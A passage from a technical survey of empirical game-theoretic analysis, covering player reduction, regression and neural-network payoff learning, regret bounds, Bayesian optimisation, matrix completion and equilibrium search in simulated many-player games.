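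Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared the methods on congestion games, local-effect games (where a strategy's payoff depends on how many players choose it or related strategies) and a simulated game in which agents extend credit to each other, using 250 random instances for each test. Most games had 12 players and six strategies, few enough to calculate the true regret of each reduced game's equilibrium. For every hierarchical reduction, they found a deviation-preserving one that needed fewer profiles and gave equilibria with lower average regret. The same was true in congestion games with 100 players and two strategies.

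They also tested the original version of twins reduction, which estimates payoffs by linear regression on the number of players choosing each strategy. Its regret was about ten times that of the other methods. Payoffs in these games are not linear in the counts. Twins reduction also needs estimates for profiles in which nearly all players choose the same strategy, and random profiles are almost never like this.

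Deviation-preserving reduction did not do better on every measure. The researchers also compared the equilibria of the reduced and unreduced games by counting the strategies that one equilibrium used and the other did not. With four players in the reduced game, the average difference in congestion games was 0.10 strategies for the deviation-preserving method and 1.05 for the hierarchical one. In the credit game with six reduced players, the hierarchical method did better, at 1.19 against 1.39. Very small reductions can also be misleading. In the unreduced credit game, no strategy was strictly dominated, meaning worse than another strategy whatever the other players did, but an analyst using twins reduction would have eliminated many as dominated. A four-player deviation-preserving reduction almost entirely removed the problem.

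Brinkman (2018), in *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, applied the method to much larger games, the largest with over 10^57 profiles. The simulated traders buy and sell one security, and a strategy determines, among other things, how much profit a trader demands before trading. Brinkman combined deviation-preserving reduction with a search that starts with restricted games of very few strategies, since many equilibria use only a few.

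According to Wellman and colleagues, these markets had up to 216 traders, and Brinkman reduced them to four or six players. Using a statistical check, Brinkman found that the reduction caused little regret relative to the inherent variability of the market models. This is encouraging, because no one could have solved the unreduced games for comparison. But the same regret looks smaller in a noisy market than in a quiet one. Large markets also suit the method particularly well, since one trader usually has little effect on another.

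### Learning payoffs from counts

A player reduction requires a fixed list of profiles, and deviation-preserving reduction often uses only one strategy's payoff from each. Regression can use any profile and every payoff in it. But in a 100-player game, a payoff function that took each player's strategy separately would need 100 inputs, and many strategies are programs with no numerical parameter to use as an input.

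*A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players* (Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman, 2018) solves both problems by describing a profile by how many players choose each strategy. If 36 of 100 players choose the first strategy, 40 the second and 24 the third, the input is (36, 40, 24). The number of inputs equals the number of strategies, however many players there are. The researchers fit a separate payoff function for each strategy, using all profiles in which at least one player chose it. The model therefore generalises across numbers of players, whereas the polynomial models for auctions generalise across bidding fractions.

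They fit the functions by Gaussian process regression, which predicts the payoff at a new profile from its similarity to the profiles in the data. A common measure of the similarity between count vectors a and b is

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. With only two strategies, one count is enough to describe a profile. If ℓ is 10, counts of 36 and 37 have a similarity of 0.995, and counts of 36 and 66 have a similarity of 0.011. The prediction at profile x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the data points x₁, x₂ and so on:

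$$\hat u(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=K^{-1}y$$

Here y is the list of observed payoffs, and K is the table of similarities between every pair of data points. Choosing α this way makes the function pass through all the observed payoffs. When the payoffs are noisy, the usual version adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, which makes the function smooth over the noise. Far from all the data, the similarities approach zero and the prediction returns to zero, or to whatever default the analyst chose.

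The choice of profiles matters as much as the choice of model. At first, Wiedenbeck and colleagues obtained payoff estimates that were accurate on average but surprisingly poor equilibria. The largest errors were at profiles with zero or one player on some strategy. Such profiles are rare in a random sample, but they matter most for finding equilibria because most equilibria use only a few of the available strategies. They fixed this by including many of these profiles in the data.

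### Averaging over the opponents

To find a mixed equilibrium, a solver needs deviation payoffs. Computing one exactly means averaging the learned function over every combination of choices the opponents could make. With 100 players and five strategies, the choices of the 99 opponents can form 4.4 million distinct combinations, and the solver needs a new average for each strategy at every step. Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested four shortcuts.

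Sampling draws opponents' profiles at random from the mixture and averages the learned function's predictions for them. This adds no systematic error to that of the learned function, but the estimate changes from one call to the next, which causes problems for most equilibrium algorithms.

Point estimation evaluates the function once, at the expected counts. It is fast and smooth, and becomes exact as the number of players grows without limit. With finitely many players, it is wrong wherever payoffs are nonlinear in the counts. Suppose the payoff includes a penalty of 0.001c², where c is the number of opponents on the first strategy, and each of 99 opponents plays that strategy with probability 0.5. The average of c² exceeds the square of the average of c by the variance of c, which is 24.75, so the point estimate of the payoff is about 0.025 too high.

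The neighbour method takes a weighted average of payoffs over the most likely profile and those within a few strategy switches of it. It is less biased than the point estimate, but its result jumps whenever a different profile becomes the most likely one, and sometimes the solver then failed to converge.

The last method replaces the sum with an integral. With many players, the counts are approximately normally distributed, and the similarity function k also has the shape of a normal curve. The average of one such curve over another has a simple formula. With two strategies, let μ be the mean and v the variance of the number of opponents on the first strategy. Then

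$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[k(c,x_i)\bigr]\approx\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+v}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu-x_i)^2}{2(\ell^2+v)}\right)$$

Each curve becomes wider and lower. In the example with 99 opponents and ℓ = 10, its width grows from 10 to 11.2 and its height falls to 0.90. The weights α stay the same, so computing the deviation payoff takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. This method was clearly the most accurate of the four, but it works only for fully symmetric games and for Gaussian processes with this similarity function.

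### Learning differences from the mean payoff

Equilibria depend on the differences between strategies' payoffs, not on their overall level. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2015), in *Learning Payoffs in Large Symmetric Games*, therefore subtracted the mean payoff of all players in a profile from each strategy's payoff and fitted a regression to the differences. They found that this improved the equilibria, but they do not report by how much. They attribute the improvement to the regression no longer having to learn broad trends that affect everyone. Their solver, replicator dynamics, needs only the strategies' relative payoffs.

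Subtracting the mean payoff can distort the estimated gain from switching strategies. When one player switches from s to r, the profile's mean payoff also changes, so the difference between the two fitted values includes the effect of the switch on the average player. This effect is normally tiny in a game with 80 players, but in a three-player auction it could be as large as the gain from switching.

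### Regression against player reduction

In 2015, Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared Gaussian process regression with deviation-preserving reduction on random games with 17 to 81 players and six to eight strategies. The reduction used ten runs per profile, while regression spread the same total number of runs over more profiles. The two methods estimated the players' average welfare about equally well with 17 players, and regression did substantially better in larger games.

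In games with 61 players, regression found equilibria with far higher regret than a two-player reduction did when each method had about 360 runs, which is enough for the reduction when there are six strategies. This was probably because large regions of the profile space had no data nearby, so regression's predictions there stayed close to zero. With as many runs as three- to seven-player reductions use, regression's equilibria had lower regret than the reductions' equilibria, by a fairly steady margin of about 50 payoff units.

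In 2018, Wiedenbeck and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 120 random games of four types with 33, 65 or 129 players. They chose these sizes to suit the reduction, since p − 1 then divides N − 1. Both methods had the same amount of noise-free data. Regression predicted deviation payoffs more accurately at every size and in nearly every type of game. The gap was slightly smaller for regret, but regression with the integral method still did clearly better.

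Their last test added noise to the payoffs of 15 random games and used budgets of up to about 25,000 runs. They tried deviation-preserving reduction with 1, 2, 20 and 100 runs per profile. For a given budget, repeating each profile up to about 20 times improved the reduction, but at 100 repeats it would have been better to simulate more profiles. Regression had lower regret than every version of the reduction. But the test included only games whose symmetric equilibria were all mixed. The reduction preserves pure symmetric equilibria exactly, so the results do not show which method is better when a game has one.

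### Learning deviation payoffs directly

The methods above learn the payoffs of pure profiles and then average them. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) instead train a neural network to predict deviation payoffs directly from the mixed strategy.

To make a training example, the analyst draws a mixed strategy σ at random, has every player draw a pure strategy from σ, and runs the simulator once on the resulting profile. If a player drew strategy s, that player's expected payoff is the deviation payoff of s against σ, because all the others drew independently from σ. A single run gives a very noisy estimate of this expected payoff, because both the opponents' choices and the simulator's chance events vary. But a network trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of its targets, and similar mixtures have similar deviation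 payoffs, so the network can pool thousands of noisy examples.

Half of the simulation runs sample mixtures spread over the whole space. The analyst then solves the learned game, runs new simulations near the candidate equilibrium, retrains the network and solves again, ten times in all. This makes the model accurate near candidate equilibria and allows larger errors elsewhere. Some of the new mixtures would give strategies negative probabilities, so the analyst moves them to the nearest valid mixture. This adds data at the edges of the space, which improved results, much as extra edge profiles helped Gaussian process regression.

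Sokota and colleagues compared this method with Gaussian process regression combined with the integral method, on games with 100 players and five strategies and budgets of up to 5,000 runs. Both approaches had similarly low regret in congestion games. The neural network had much lower regret in two harder types of game, whose payoffs combine polynomials with long-period waves. The comparison somewhat favoured the network, because the researchers had tuned its design on games of the same size. They could not test more strategies or larger budgets, because Gaussian process regression needed too much computation.

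Sokota and colleagues scaled the payoffs to a standard deviation of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network still found equilibria about as good as those that Gaussian process regression found from the same number of noise-free runs. The method also worked in games with 10,000 players and many strategies, and in games with 1,200 players divided into several roles, such as buyers and sellers. In one type of game, regret fell as the number of players rose, possibly because each run then covers more of the strategies. Early experiments suggested that adding strategies worsens performance much faster when the game has about as many strategies as players.

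### Learning roles and local interactions

All these methods require knowing in advance which players are interchangeable. But in a simulated social network or ad market, every agent may have its own payoff function. Li and Wellman (2020) try to discover a simplifying structure from the payoff data in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*.

The K-Roles algorithm assumes that the players fall into a few groups with similar incentives. At each step, it simulates profiles near the current candidate equilibrium and estimates every player's deviation payoffs there. It then groups players with similar deviation payoffs, fits one payoff function per group to the counts of choices in each group, and solves the resulting game.

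Li and Wellman tested K-Roles on a game with 300 players, three actions and three hidden roles, adding 100 noisy runs per step. Their benchmark was the 2008 method of Ficici and co-authors, which sorts players into two groups by average payoff and fits linear functions. Within a few steps, K-Roles had lower regret than the benchmark, even when the benchmark had 1,000 runs. It also quickly recovered the hidden roles.

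Their other algorithm, G3L, assumes that each player's payoff depends on only a few others. For each player, it adds or removes one neighbour at a time, choosing the change that most reduces the error in predicting that player's payoffs, up to a maximum neighbourhood size. It estimates the payoff for each combination of choices within the neighbourhood by averaging the player's payoffs over all runs in which that combination occurred. This is direct estimation on a much smaller table. In a 100-player game with two actions per player and neighbourhoods of six, including the player itself, each player's table has 64 entries instead of 2^100.

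The test was a voting game in which players trade off their own preference against agreement with their neighbours. The benchmark was iterated best response, where randomly chosen players switch in turn to whatever is best for them at that point. Both methods used 1,000 runs:

| Players | Parties to vote for | Regret with G3L | Regret with iterated best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.315 |
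| 100 | 3 | 0.298 | 0.513 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.661 |

On average, G3L found about 91% of each player's true neighbours in the two-party games but only 70% in the three-party games. Each table grows faster with three parties, so Li and Wellman had to lower the maximum neighbourhood size from six to four, which is below the average of about five neighbours per player.

Real games rarely fit either structure perfectly, so Li and Wellman also tested a 100-player game whose structure can be adjusted from nearly symmetric to nearly local. K-Roles had the lowest regret near the symmetric end. G3L had the lowest near the local end, but K-Roles was almost as good there, so an analyst who does not know the structure could reasonably try K-Roles first.

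### One model for a family of games

Analysts often want to know how an equilibrium changes with the rules of a market, such as the number of bidders or the minimum price. They usually pick a few settings and analyse a separate game for each. *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (Gatchel and Wiedenbeck, 2023) extends deviation-payoff learning by giving the network the setting as an additional input. A single model then covers the family of games, and simulations at one setting help predict payoffs at others. These models were more accurate than existing approaches and needed far less data.

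Gatchel and Wellman (2026), in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, apply the idea to games where players have private information. Their example is an advertising auction with five bidders, four slots and ten strategies. The games in the family differ in the reserve, the minimum bid that can win a slot. They trained one kind of model to predict each strategy's payoff averaged over all the values a bidder might have. Another kind, the interim model, also takes the bidder's own value and quality score as inputs. Averaging its predictions over many random bidders estimates the same quantity as the simpler model.

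The models learned from reserves between 0.01 and 8 and were equally accurate in that range, but only the interim model stayed reliable above 8. For reserves from 8 to 15, Gatchel and Wellman solved the learned games and checked the candidate equilibria by extensive simulation. On average, 44% of the simpler model's candidates had regret above the tolerance of 0.01, compared with 2% for the interim model. A plausible reason is that a high reserve excludes all but a few strong bidders, and the interim model can learn this from the bidders' own values. When they trained both kinds of model only on reserves up to 4 or 5, the interim model had no clear advantage above those reserves.

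Extrapolation mattered for the seller's decision. Revenue was highest for reserves between about 6 and 8. The simpler model yielded too few valid equilibria at higher reserves to rule out another peak near 11, but the interim model's results did rule one out.

The interim model also revealed a profitable strategy missing from the set. Gatchel and Wellman divided bidders into five groups by the highest bid they could afford, adjusted for quality, and assigned each group whichever of the ten strategies the model predicted would be best for it. Constructing this combined strategy took no new runs. In simulation, it gained more than 0.01 against the equilibria at the revenue-maximising reserves, so none of those profiles would count as an equilibrium at the study's tolerance if the strategy were added to the set.

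## Bias, variance and what each method can guarantee

Direct estimation averages the runs of a single profile, so its payoff estimate is unbiased but noisy. Given the same runs, regression has less noise because it uses all of them to fit one function, but it may have a bias that adding runs does not remove.

Suppose the analyst makes m runs of each of K profiles, and the payoff varies from run to run with variance v. Direct estimation then has an error variance of v/m in each entry. A least-squares fit with p coefficients turns the K averages into K fitted values, but these can move in only p independent ways, so the fit keeps only p/K of the noise. Averaged over the profiles, the mean squared errors are

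$$\text{direct: }\frac{v}{m}\qquad\qquad \text{regression: }\frac{p}{K}\cdot\frac{v}{m}+B^2$$

where B² is the average squared bias. Regression is more accurate when B² is below (1 − p/K)v/m.

For example, let K be 25, p be 5 and v be 1, as when the analyst fits a separable quadratic to every pairing of five bidding fractions:

| Runs per profile | Error variance, direct | Variance, regression | Regression is more accurate if its typical bias is below |
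|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| 900 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.009 |

The middle row matches the lowest noise in the 2007 experiments on the two-bidder auction, so a fairly crude model could still be more accurate than direct estimation throughout that test. The auction's own noise is much smaller, with payoffs at the fractions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 having an average variance of 0.024 between runs. The separable quadratic has a typical bias of 0.025 on those nine payoffs and is more accurate than direct estimation only up to about 17 runs per profile. The full quadratic has a typical bias of 0.009 and is more accurate up to about 100 runs.

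With N = Km total runs, the variance is Kv/N for direct estimation and averages pv/N across the table for regression. Enlarging the table without adding runs makes every direct estimate noisier but does not change the average variance of the fit. With five equally spaced fractions, however, the fitted payoff has almost three times as much variance in the corners of the table as in its most precise entries.

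### Errors that cancel

Payoff accuracy is only a proxy for accuracy about equilibria. An error that shifts the payoffs of all a player's strategies equally, such as understating every payoff in the auction by 0.5, leaves the equilibria unchanged because regret depends only on payoff differences.

Suppose that a fitted function understates the payoff of each fraction s by 0.5s. Its errors are at most 0.5 and average 0.25, but its slope is wrong. The symmetric equilibrium moves to 0.286, where a bidder earns 0.238 and could gain 0.015 by switching. An error of 0.1s moves the equilibrium only to 0.435, where regret is just 0.001 because payoffs are nearly flat around the best reply.

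Regression is particularly good at reducing noise in payoff differences. In the earlier example of five equally spaced fractions, with v = 1 and 100 runs per profile, the estimated payoff gap between the middle fraction and its neighbour against a given opponent has a standard error of 0.14 under direct estimation with independent runs and 0.019 under the separable quadratic. The quadratic reduces the variance of this gap by a factor of 58, but that of a typical entry by only a factor of five. It estimates the gap more precisely by assuming that it is the same against all five opponents and by using data from the outer fractions. When the gap depends on the opponent, this assumption distorts the estimated slope.

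### A low average error does not bound regret

Analysts usually test a regression on payoffs that they kept out of the fit. A model can do well on this test and still get the equilibrium wrong. In one constructed game, two players each choose among 100 strategies. Strategy A earns 0.6 against everything, and the other 99 strategies earn 0.5, except that strategy Z earns 1.0 against A. A fitted model predicts every payoff exactly except that one, which it puts at 0.5. The model therefore predicts that both players choosing A is an equilibrium, but either player could gain 0.4 by switching to Z.

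The fitted game has its equilibrium at (A, A). The true regret there is 0.4, because a player who switches to Z earns 1.0 instead of 0.6. Yet the average absolute error over the 10,000 payoffs is 0.00005, and a random check of 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of missing the only wrong one. In a table of K payoffs, a single error can be as large as √K times the root-mean-square error, or 100 times here.

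The Gaussian processes of Wiedenbeck and colleagues at first failed in this way because their largest errors were at profiles that random samples rarely include.

An ε-Nash guarantee requires a known limit on the payoff error at every profile, not just a low average error. With such a limit, the uniform-approximation theorem applies to a fitted game too. In direct estimation, the limit comes from the number of runs. In regression, it has to come from outside the data, for example from knowledge of how fast payoffs can change. In the auction, with both fractions between 0.3 and 0.9, a bidder's payoff never changes by more than 0.48 per unit of its own fraction. If the analyst has accurate payoffs for fractions 0.05 apart, every fraction is within 0.025 of a sampled one, so its payoff can exceed that of the nearest sampled fraction by at most 0.012. The 0.48 limit comes from the auction's formula,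 and an analyst who had only a simulator would have to assume it.

Lanier and colleagues give a bound for tables in which the analyst simulates some entries and predicts the rest. With high probability, the true regret is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{solve}}+2\,(\zeta+\beta w)$$

Here ε_solve is the regret left by the solver in the estimated game, ζ is the margin for sampling error in the simulated entries, and β is the largest error in any predicted entry. For each strategy a player could switch to, the opponent's equilibrium strategy puts some total probability on pairings with predicted payoffs, and w is the largest such total for either player.

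Running the same profiles more times shrinks ζ but leaves β unchanged, and Lanier and colleagues do not claim to know β in advance. In the constructed game, β is 0.5. If the payoff of Z against A is a prediction, w is 1 and the bound is about 1, which is too large to be useful. If the analyst simulates every strategy against A, w drops to zero and β no longer affects the bound.

Lanier and colleagues prove that a rule that chooses what to simulate using only strategy descriptions and past payoffs can miss the decisive entry in the payoff table. Their proof uses a weak attacker strategy that the analyst has simulated many times and an untried one with an identical description that is the best reply to every opposing strategy. The model predicts that both are weak, so the rule never tries the strong one. The resulting regret doesn't shrink as the simulation budget grows, unless the budget is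 large enough to simulate the whole table.

### Choosing how coarse a model to fit

The best balance between bias and variance depends on the bias, which the analyst does not know, but cross-validation can estimate the combined error from the data. The analyst splits the runs into, say, ten parts, fits each candidate model to nine, measures its squared error on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. The analyst then chooses the model with the lowest average error. Jordan and Wellman (2009) proposed this for empirical games and called the danger of choosing the wrong model generalization risk.

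The score includes the noise of the test runs themselves, which no model can predict. In the example with 25 profiles, 100 runs each and v = 1, direct estimation scores about 1.01 and an unbiased five-coefficient fit scores about 1.002. This difference of about 0.008 is measurable because both models predict the same test runs, so most of the noise cancels and the standard error of the difference is about 0.004. If the two models had separate test runs, the standard error would be about 0.04, which is too large to show which model predicts better.

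Merging two similar strategies is the simplest kind of coarser model. Suppose their true payoffs against some opponent differ by Δ, and the analyst has m runs of each. Pooling the runs halves the variance, from v/m to v/(2m), but puts each estimate off by Δ/2. The merged estimate is more accurate when

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4}<\frac{v}{2m},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \Delta<\sqrt{\frac{2v}{m}}$$

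With v = 1, this means a difference below 0.14 at 100 runs and below 0.014 at 10,000, so the right model becomes finer as data accumulate. But the analyst cannot tell from the merged game which of the two strategies is better, and a player who picks the worse one loses up to Δ. Whether that loss matters depends on how much regret the analyst will accept.

Cross-validation that leaves out single runs tests predictions only for profiles that are already in the data, while leaving out all the runs of a profile tests how well the model predicts payoffs for profiles with no data, which direct estimation cannot do. Neither test reveals an error like the one at Z unless the data include that payoff, so cross-validation helps choose between models but does not guarantee anything about the equilibrium.

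### Simulating where the model is uncertain

Instead of choosing all the profiles in advance, the analyst can let the fitted model direct the next run. This is Bayesian optimization: fit a cheap model to the runs so far, score each possible run by how useful it looks, make the run with the highest score, and fit the model again. Gaussian processes suit the purpose because they come with a variance for every prediction:

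$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here **k**(x) is the list of similarities between profile x and the profiles in the data, and K is the same noise-adjusted table of similarities that Gaussian processes use for prediction. With a single noise-free data point and a similarity of 1 between a profile and itself, the variance is 0 at that point, 0.63 one length scale away, and close to 1 far away.

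The variance formula does not include the observed payoffs, which affect the variance only through settings such as the length scale, which the analyst usually fits to the data. The stated uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how far x is from the data, assuming a certain smoothness. If payoffs jump somewhere, the variance nearby will be too small, and the search may never go there.

One way to score a profile is by the probability that it is an equilibrium, as proposed in *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria* (Picheny, Binois and Habbal, 2016). The score is the product, over players, of the probability that each player's strategy is a best reply. It uses the variance of payoff differences, so errors that two strategies share cancel. Suppose each of two players has one alternative, which the model puts 0.02 below the current strategy, and every prediction has a standard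 deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the profile is an equilibrium with probability 0.58. If the errors of a player's two strategies have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for neighbouring strategies in a smooth model, the probability is 0.97.

Picheny and colleagues point out that this rule is short-sighted because it favours profiles that already look good. Their method instead picks the run that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On several synthetic games, it found equilibria reliably with a fraction of the runs that derivative-based algorithms needed. The method covers only pure equilibria on a finite grid of strategies, and an ordinary Gaussian process becomes too slow beyond a few thousand data points.

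*Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games* (Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2018) models an approximate regret surface and searches for its lowest point. The method takes one noisy sample per profile instead of averaging several. For a regression, this need not waste runs, because its average variance depends on the total number of runs, and spreading them over more profiles leaves fewer gaps. In synthetic games with noise or many dimensions, the method reduced regret more than hierarchical and discretised methods did.

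Some later methods come with a proof that the search improves. Tay and co-authors published one in 2023, and *No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes* (Han, Zhang and Chen, 2024) restricts the search to a region around the current estimate of the equilibrium. "No-regret" here means that the average regret of the profiles tried tends to zero as the search continues. These proofs assume that the payoff function has the smoothness specified in the Gaussian process model, so they still require outside knowledge. They also concern a long search, whereas an analyst with 50 runs left wants to know about one particular profile.

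### Completing a table from a few entries

Matrix completion estimates missing payoffs without a numerical description of the strategies, assuming only that the payoff table has low rank. This means the table is the sum of a few tables in which each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. If a two-by-two table has rank 1, with 2 and 4 in the top row and 3 below the 2, the missing entry must be 3 × 4/2 = 6. An additive model would give 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

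*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* applies the idea to α-rank, a method from evolutionary game theory for ranking strategies. For n strategies and a payoff table of rank r, the number of entries needed grows in proportion to nr log n, whether the payoffs are exact or noisy. At rank 5, nr log n is about 35,000 for 1,000 strategies, compared with a million entries in the table, and about 320 for 21 strategies, compared with 441. The saving therefore matters mainly for large tables. These figures leave out the constant of proportionality, which could be well above 1.

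A low-rank payoff table can still contain a surprising entry. The constructed game's table has rank 2, but it would have rank 1 if the payoff of 1.0 were 0.5, so an analyst who never simulates Z against A would fill the gap with 0.5 and see nothing wrong. Proofs about matrix completion therefore usually add the assumption that no small group of entries accounts for much of the table's structure. This is a strong assumption for a game, because a single profitable deviation is such an entry.

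Analysts with a fixed set of recorded payoffs cannot simulate the doubtful entries. According to Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Shao and co-authors (2025) handle this case by combining low-rank completion with conservative critics, which are learned estimates that err on the low side where data are thin. This caution makes sense when choosing one's own strategy, but it can mislead when judging an equilibrium, because underestimating the payoff of an untested deviation makes the equilibrium look more stable than it is.

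A cautious estimate of regret needs a high value for each deviation and a low value for the equilibrium itself. Nguyen and Wellman train several neural networks on recorded games and take the highest and lowest payoffs that any network predicts:

$$\max_r\,\overline{u}_i(r,\sigma_{-i})-\underline{u}_i(\sigma)$$

Suppose the networks predict payoffs from 0.4 to 0.9 for a deviation, with an average of 0.65, and from 0.55 to 0.65 for the equilibrium, with an average of 0.6. The average predictions imply a gain of 0.05 from deviating. The pessimistic estimate, which subtracts the lowest equilibrium prediction from the highest deviation prediction, is 0.35. The range is only a rough guide, since networks trained on the same data may all be wrong in the same direction.

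In a two-player bargaining game, Nguyen and Wellman compared ordinary replicator dynamics with a version designed to lower this pessimistic regret. When they used their own method to generate the strategies, the pessimistic version produced a final profile with lower true regret on five of six datasets. For instance, on 2,000 games recorded between near-equilibrium strategies, average regret fell from 0.88 to 0.64. More caution during training made the payoffs more accurate but didn't always reduce regret. Moderate settings did best, apparently because extreme caution kept the search away from valuable strategies. They add that a fixed dataset usually can't confirm that a profile is an equilibrium, because it rarely covers enough of the possible deviations.

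### The main objection to each method

The main objection to direct estimation is how much simulation it takes, particularly when the set of strategies keeps growing. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a popular method that grows the set, solves the current payoff table, trains a new strategy against the solution, adds it to the set and simulates it against the others. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) cuts out those payoff simulations and performs competitively in much less time. But its experiments also show that without a payoff table, the method can't compute the equilibrium of the current strategy set, so it has to return some other mixture, which may be easier to exploit. In practice, the method keeps a rough table as a substitute. Simulation time is therefore a good reason to simulate fewer entries, but not to do without payoffs.

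Regression is hardest to trust for strategy profiles that nobody has simulated, because its errors there are unknown and can determine which profiles appear to be equilibria. Direct estimation arguably has the same weakness. To keep the payoff table small enough to simulate, the analyst leaves strategies out, which amounts to assuming that none of them is a profitable deviation. A rough prediction for an omitted strategy may at least suggest simulating it. This justifies using regression to find candidates, but not trusting an equilibrium that rests on predictions alone.

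Lanier and colleagues compared a table that mixed simulated and predicted payoffs with a fully simulated one. They tested both in two games with 21 strategies per player, building up the strategy sets over twelve rounds. The mixed table used 256 simulation runs and the full one 784. In one game, where payoffs vary smoothly with each strategy's hidden quality, regret was 0.024 of the payoff range with the mixed table and 0.036 with the full table, a difference that was not statistically significant.

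In Colonel Blotto, where each side divides its soldiers among several battlefields, the full table was clearly better, at 0.045 against 0.082. Blotto's equilibria use twelve strategies per player, compared with two in the smooth game, so far more of its payoffs affect the answer and predicting them helps less. In a separate test with complete strategy sets, two progressive-sampling algorithms matched the combined method in both games only when the budget reached a hundred times what one full table requires.

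## Testing an equilibrium inside the restricted game

An equilibrium of an estimated payoff table has zero regret in that table by definition, whatever its true regret. The spurious equilibrium at (0.7, 0.7) in the two-bidder auction, for instance, has a true regret of 0.019. Likewise, an equilibrium of a fitted payoff function has zero regret under that function, however badly the function fits.

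New runs remove this bias but introduce one in the opposite direction. Suppose the analyst runs new simulations of a candidate and ten possible deviations, all with the same true payoff, so the true regret is zero. If the eleven estimates have independent errors of equal size, each is equally likely to be the highest, so some deviation looks profitable ten times out of eleven. The estimated regret averages about 1.6 standard errors of a single payoff because it is the maximum of several noisy gains.

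This bias always affects mixed equilibria, because all the strategies that a player mixes in equilibrium earn the same true payoff. Reeves proposed drawing many plausible payoff tables and reporting how often a candidate's regret is exactly zero. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, object that a mixed profile's regret is almost never exactly zero in these tables, even when the profile is a true equilibrium.

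Quadrupling the runs halves the bias. The analyst can also split the new runs, using one half to pick the deviation that looks most profitable and the other half to measure its gain. The measured gain is unbiased for that deviation, but another deviation may be better, so on average the estimate is at or below the true regret. In the example with eleven equal payoffs, the estimate averages zero.

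### The profiles a check needs

To test whether a pure profile is an equilibrium, the analyst needs its payoffs and those of every profile that differs from it in one player's strategy. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, gives the example of a market with 100 participants and three strategies each. Each participant has two alternatives, so the test takes 201 of the roughly 5 × 10^47 profiles. If the participants are interchangeable, the game has 5,151 distinct profiles, and testing one in which everyone plays the same strategy takes three, the profile itself and one for each alternative.

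A mixed candidate takes more. The analyst needs every pure profile that can occur when the players follow the mixture, and every profile that results when one of them switches to a strategy outside it. In a game with n interchangeable players and |S| strategies, a candidate that mixes k strategies requires

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}+(|S|-k)\binom{n+k-2}{n-1}$$

distinct profiles. For the scheduling game with five agents and 21 strategies, this gives:

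| Strategies in the candidate | Profiles to simulate | Share of all 53,130 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 101 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1,246 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 9,867 | 19% |
| 21 | 53,130 | 100% |

Lanier and colleagues count the profiles needed to check a candidate when two players have different strategy sets. If the players have n₁ and n₂ strategies and the candidate uses k₁ and k₂ of them, the check takes n₁k₂ + n₂k₁ − k₁k₂ profiles. In their games with 21 strategies per player, that is 80 of the 441 profiles when each player mixes two strategies, and 360 when each mixes twelve. They suggest estimating this number before simulating. If it is close to the total number of profiles, the analyst may as well simulate them all.

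### Searching an incomplete table

An analyst can look for an equilibrium before the payoff table is complete. Wellman and colleagues describe a search that solves every part of the game for which all profiles have payoffs. Each solution is a candidate equilibrium of the full game. The analyst rejects a candidate if any deviation from it gains more than the chosen tolerance, and confirms it if all its deviations have been simulated and none does.

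Suppose that in the three-bidder auction with the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the analyst has simulated only the four profiles that use 0.5 and 0.7. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who switches to 0.7 earns 25.6, so this profile is a candidate equilibrium. Simulating one more profile shows that a bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. This gain of 0.1 confirms the candidate if the tolerance is 0.5 but refutes it if the tolerance is 0.05. If the candidate is refuted, the search simulates two more profiles to complete the game on 0.3 and 0.5, and finds that everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium in this smaller game. A last profile, the eighth of ten, shows that switching from 0.3 to 0.7 does not increase a bidder's payoff.

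The search can run out of candidate equilibria. In a three-player game with strategies A, B and C, everyone playing A may be the only equilibrium of the game restricted to A and B, but C may be the best reply to it. The other two pairs of strategies may fail in the same way, with B the best reply to everyone playing C and A the best reply to everyone playing B. To find the equilibrium, the analyst then has to simulate the one remaining profile, in which each player uses a different strategy.

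*Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) studies minimum-regret-first search, which looks for pure-strategy candidates. For each simulated profile, the algorithm records the largest gain among the deviations simulated so far, which is a lower bound on the profile's regret. At each step, it takes the unconfirmed profile with the smallest bound, simulates one of the deviations not yet simulated, and updates the bounds. It prefers deviations to strategies that have most often raised the deviating player's payoff earlier in the search.

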